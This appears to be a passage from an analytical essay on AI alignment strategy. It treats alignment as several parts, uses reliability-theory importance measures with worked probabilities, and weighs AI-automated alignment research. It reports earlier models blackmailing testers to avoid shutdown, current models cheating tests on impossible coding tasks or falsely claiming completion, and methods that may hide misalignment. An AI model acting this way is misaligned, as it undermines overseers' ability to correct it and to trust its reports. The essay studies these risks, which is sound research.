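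A technical solution can replace coordination only if developers use it. Hubinger thinks developers would probably succeed if they only had to train away easily detected misbehaviour, a task he compares to building a steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that people would probably still die in that case unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. If one company skips a simple safety method, other companies' care won't make its system safe. Some care may therefore be needed however easy the technical problem is, although less would be needed if the method were cheap and also made AI more useful.

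Coordination can replace technical work for a while. A ban on building more capable AI would protect people without any progress on alignment, but only as long as every government kept enforcing it.

### Getting AI to solve the remaining parts

The most ambitious substitute is AI that does alignment research itself. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, argues that people can leave the question of how to align a superintelligence to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it with the work more than they trust themselves. Leike reasons that if people could eventually find the answer, such a model could too. People could also follow its work, because alignment research is their own field.

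If solving one of five independent parts gave researchers AI help that raised the chance of solving each of the other four from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of solving all five would rise from 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, to 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.39. Most of the remaining risk would then come from the part that had to be solved first.

Leike's evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. Earlier versions would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. By January 2026, its models also wrote nearly all the code for alignment research and did most of the reading of test transcripts. But Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks whose results people can't score reliably. He thinks researchers spend only a small part of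 their time on decisions that depend on research taste, so automating the rest would still help a great deal.

How much AI help can replace earlier work also depends on when that help arrives. In his 2021 exchange with Soares, Carlsmith expected years of work with increasingly useful AI assistants. Soares thought the final stage would already have begun by the time AI could contribute much to AI progress. He thought that stage might last three months or three years, but that its length mattered much less than how well people had prepared.

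In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger supports using AIs as researchers but says people must still work on the hard parts themselves. They have to align an AI researcher before they can rely on it, and to do that they may have to solve some of the problems they wanted to give it. He adds that people who haven't studied the hard problems won't know what to build the AI researcher for or how to judge its results, and that a race could leave the AI researcher too little time.

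The AI researcher could also mislead people unintentionally. If it finds no way to align the next system, people can still decide not to deploy that system. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that people could wrongly believe the AI had succeeded even if every study was correct, because someone has to combine the studies into one judgement and may misjudge how correlated the studies' errors are.

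Suppose, for example, that a new system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that it passes five safety studies. An aligned system would always pass, and a misaligned one would pass each study 20% of the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the system is misaligned is about 0.03%. But suppose all five studies rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false in a way that lets a misaligned system pass them all. Even if a misaligned system would still pass each study 20% of the time overall, the chance that the system is misaligned is about 9%. Developers who assumed independence would have underestimated that chance by a factor of almost 300.

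Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make this problem worse. Agents that share training data and internal weights will make similar mistakes, and they can produce more studies than anyone can check for hidden connections between them. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Among current models given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can still catch most such errors, but that may change as the tasks get harder.

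Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. This would catch accidental errors, but copies of one model could repeat the same mistake in judgement each time. A reader of his essay similarly argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. The reader added that researchers can't simply check the judgement calls separately, because even routine coding involves many of them, such as which results to plot.

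AI help could therefore make several parts easier, but it would add a new required part, because people would need to know whether to trust the help. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks people should try extremely hard to automate the research, but that restraint in building more capable AI remains extremely important because the work will still take time.

### How uncertain need changes the chance of survival

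Suppose each of the five parts has a 0.5 chance of being required and a 0.6 chance of being solved, all independently. A part causes a catastrophe only if it is both required and unsolved, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance of survival is therefore 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, about four times the chance when all five parts are certainly required.

The table compares this with other assumptions about which parts are needed. In the right-hand column, the parts' chances of being solved are linked through the easy and hard worlds from the earlier example. In every row after the first, each part has a 0.5 chance of being needed.

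| Which parts are required | Parts solved independently | Easy and hard worlds |
|---|---|---|
| All five, for certain | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Each with probability 0.5, independently | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| All or none, whichever world it is | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| All in the hard world, none in the easy one | – | 0.50 |
| All in the easy world, none in the hard one | – | 0.89 |

Survival is more likely if either all the parts are required or none are, because half the time people need none of them. It also depends on whether people need the parts in the easy world or the hard one. If they need them only in the hard world, they survive in the easy world but almost never in the hard one. If they need them only in the easy world, they usually solve them there, and they survive in the hard world because they need none.

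A weaker link between need and difficulty may matter less. Suppose each part is independently required with probability 0.2 in the easy world and 0.8 in the hard one. The chance of survival is then 0.48, almost the same as the 0.49 in the table's second row. In the hard world, people would probably fail even if about half the parts were required, so requiring more adds little risk.

The harder alignment is, the more of its parts probably need to be solved. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, each harder level adds to the list of methods people need. For example, if networks learn to hide their aims even from very good supervisors, alignment becomes harder, and people need tools for reading networks' internals as well as human ratings and improved supervision.

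Some parts may also become more necessary as AI becomes more capable. Hubinger points out that people can still check current models by reading their work, so developers haven't yet had to supervise systems smarter than themselves. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike and Hubinger agree that this crucial problem still lies ahead. Current models' good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether developers will need to solve it.

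In some worlds where alignment is hard, though, people could survive without solving the technical parts by not building the system (last row of the table). But Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

### The chance that one part is decisive

Engineers have studied decisive parts in reliability theory, which works out how likely a system is to fail from how likely its components are to fail. In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced a measure of how important a component is. For independent components it equals

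P(system works | component works) − P(system works | component fails),

which is the probability that the component is decisive. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) notes that it doesn't depend on the component's own reliability, only on that of the others.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) gives an example of a system that needs all three of its components, which have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. The system works with probability 0.903. A component is decisive when the other two both work. This has probability 0.99 × 0.96, or 0.950, for the 0.95 component and 0.912 for the 0.99 component, so the least reliable component matters most. If the system needed only one working component, the most reliable one would matter most. A component would then be decisive only when the other two both failed, which has probability 0.002 for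 the 0.99 component and 0.0004 for the 0.95 component.

Two systems can be equally reliable and still depend on their parts in different ways. Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components*, describe two such systems, each with four components. The first works if A and at least one of B, C and D work, or if B, C and D all work. The second works if A and B, B and C, or C and D work. If each component works independently with probability 0.6, both systems work with probability 0.648. Both can work without A, but A is decisive, meaning that its success or failure determines whether the system works, 72% of the time in the first system and 24% of the time in the second, where B and C are each decisive 48% of the time. Two people who agree on the chance of survival and on how hard each part is could therefore still disagree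 about which part to work on.

Two analyses can't assign different importance to a part just because one describes what survival needs and the other describes what catastrophe needs. Arriaza and colleagues note that Birnbaum's reliability measure gives each component the same importance when working and failing are swapped throughout the system.

If a common cause affects how hard the parts are, estimating the chance that one part is decisive requires imagining a change in that part alone. The table compares independent parts with the easy and hard worlds. It also shows how much the chance of a good outcome would rise if researchers could guarantee a solution to one part without affecting the others.

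| Parts needed | Decisive, independent | Decisive, two worlds | Gain from a guarantee, independent | Gain from a guarantee, two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| At least three | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.138 | 0.079 |
| At least one | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.119 |

A common cause makes the five parts more likely to succeed or fail together, which changes how often one part is decisive. If all five are needed, a part is decisive when researchers solve the other four, which becomes more likely. If one is enough, a part is decisive when the other four fail, which also becomes more likely. If three are needed, a part is decisive when exactly two of the others succeed, which becomes less likely.

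A part that is often decisive may still be a poor target for more work. When all five parts are needed, the common cause makes each part three times as likely to be decisive but cuts the gain from guaranteeing its success by more than half. In the easy world, where the other parts usually succeed, researchers would probably have solved this one anyway. In the hard world, they are more likely to fail at it, but at least one of the other four almost always fails too.

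### Which worlds research helps in

Suppose researchers could raise their chance of solving one part by the same small amount in both worlds. If all five parts are needed, more than 99% of the benefit comes in the easy world, because researchers very rarely solve all of the other four in the hard one. If one part is enough, practically all of the benefit comes in the hard world, because researchers nearly always solve at least one other part in the easy one. If three are needed, about 94% of the benefit comes in the hard world.

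When there are more than two possible worlds, those of intermediate difficulty often matter most. The table shows how much a guaranteed solution to one part would raise the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points, in worlds of different difficulty.

| Chance of solving each part | All five needed | Three needed | One needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
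| 50% | 3.1 | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 15.8 | 23.7 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 1.3 | 77.4 |

The last column overstates the value of work in the hardest worlds because it assumes a guaranteed solution, which is least realistic there. If the same effort raised the chance of solving a part from 5% to only 10%, it would add about 4 points.

Anthropic's advice in 2023 broadly fits this pattern. The company described optimistic scenarios, in which existing training methods are mostly sufficient; pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control very capable AI; and intermediate ones, in which enough scientific work can prevent catastrophe. It preferred a portfolio of research that would help most in the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to make a big difference. In the easier intermediate scenarios, it expected a lot of progress from improving methods that use AI systems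 to help train other AI systems. In the harder ones, understanding networks' internals seemed most promising to it.

The company didn't say how many of these research directions had to succeed, and that number affects which of them is most valuable. If any one of several would be enough, Dung and Mai's preference for methods unlike the existing ones makes sense. If all are required, researchers should first look for the one least likely to succeed, since the others can't make up for its failure.

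Hubinger's November 2025 update puts more emphasis on worlds where alignment is hard. He wants more work on problems that developers haven't fully faced yet, such as supervising systems that people can't check and predicting how training will generalise. He also recommends deliberately building small misaligned models, so that researchers can practise on a problem while they still know how to recognise it. If every part of alignment must be solved, his advice makes sense as long as the hard parts are solvable, but it would achieve little if people were bound to fail at several of them.

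*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports Chris Olah's advice to work on any method that others would neglect and that would reduce the risk in some scenarios. If the levels form one scale, the next unsolved level is the most valuable to work on. Suppose all ten levels are equally likely and developers have mastered the methods for the first three. Mastering level 4 would raise their chance of success from 30% to 40%. Learning to read networks' internals for level 6 would add nothing until they had also mastered levels 4 and 5. It would help sooner if it could replace some of the supervision at those levels.

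### Learning that a part is solved and solving it

Learning that one part has been solved can raise the estimated chance of a good outcome more than deliberately solving that part would. Suppose all five parts are needed in both the easy and hard worlds. Learning that ordinary research has solved one of them raises the chance from 0.39 to 0.65, mostly because this is evidence for the easy world. Guaranteeing that solution in both worlds would raise the chance only to 0.41. When three parts are needed, the news raises the chance from 0.55 to 0.85, while the guarantee raises it to 0.63.

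Most real successes lie in between. Suppose a very large programme had a 95% chance of solving its part in the easy world and a 60% chance in the hard one. Its success would raise the chance of solving another part from 0.6 to 0.68. A success by an ordinary programme, with only a 25% chance in the hard world, would raise it to 0.80. The more effort people concentrate on one part, the less evidence its solution gives about the others. For example, AI agents developed a training method to pass a single prompt-injection test, and it barely helped on another test of the same failure.

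Work on one part can still help with others if its results carry over. Better tools for reading networks could improve supervision and help researchers see how training generalises. Researchers may also be able to change a common cause directly. If they raised the chance of the easy world by 5 percentage points, for example with a training method that generalises better, the chance of a good outcome would rise by 3.9 points when all five parts are needed and by 4.5 when three are. Raising the chance of solving one part by 5 points in both worlds would add only 2.0 and 0.6 points in those two cases. Developers can't change how difficult a particular kind of network is to align, but they can choose a different kind or take more time.

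Failed research can be useful evidence. Anthropic said that in a pessimistic scenario its job would be to show that safety methods don't work and to persuade the world's institutions to prevent dangerous AI. Work on a technical part of the problem could then save people even if nobody solved that part, provided that researchers had tried hard enough for their failure to be informative.

Work on an inadequate method can also do harm. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that such a method may make AI more useful and hide its misalignment, so that developers deploy a system they would otherwise have distrusted. Birnbaum's measure doesn't normally allow for this, because engineers usually assume that repairing a component never makes the whole system worse. If a method is enough when alignment is easy but only hides the problem when alignment is hard, research on it could raise the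 chance of survival in the easy case and lower it in the hard one.
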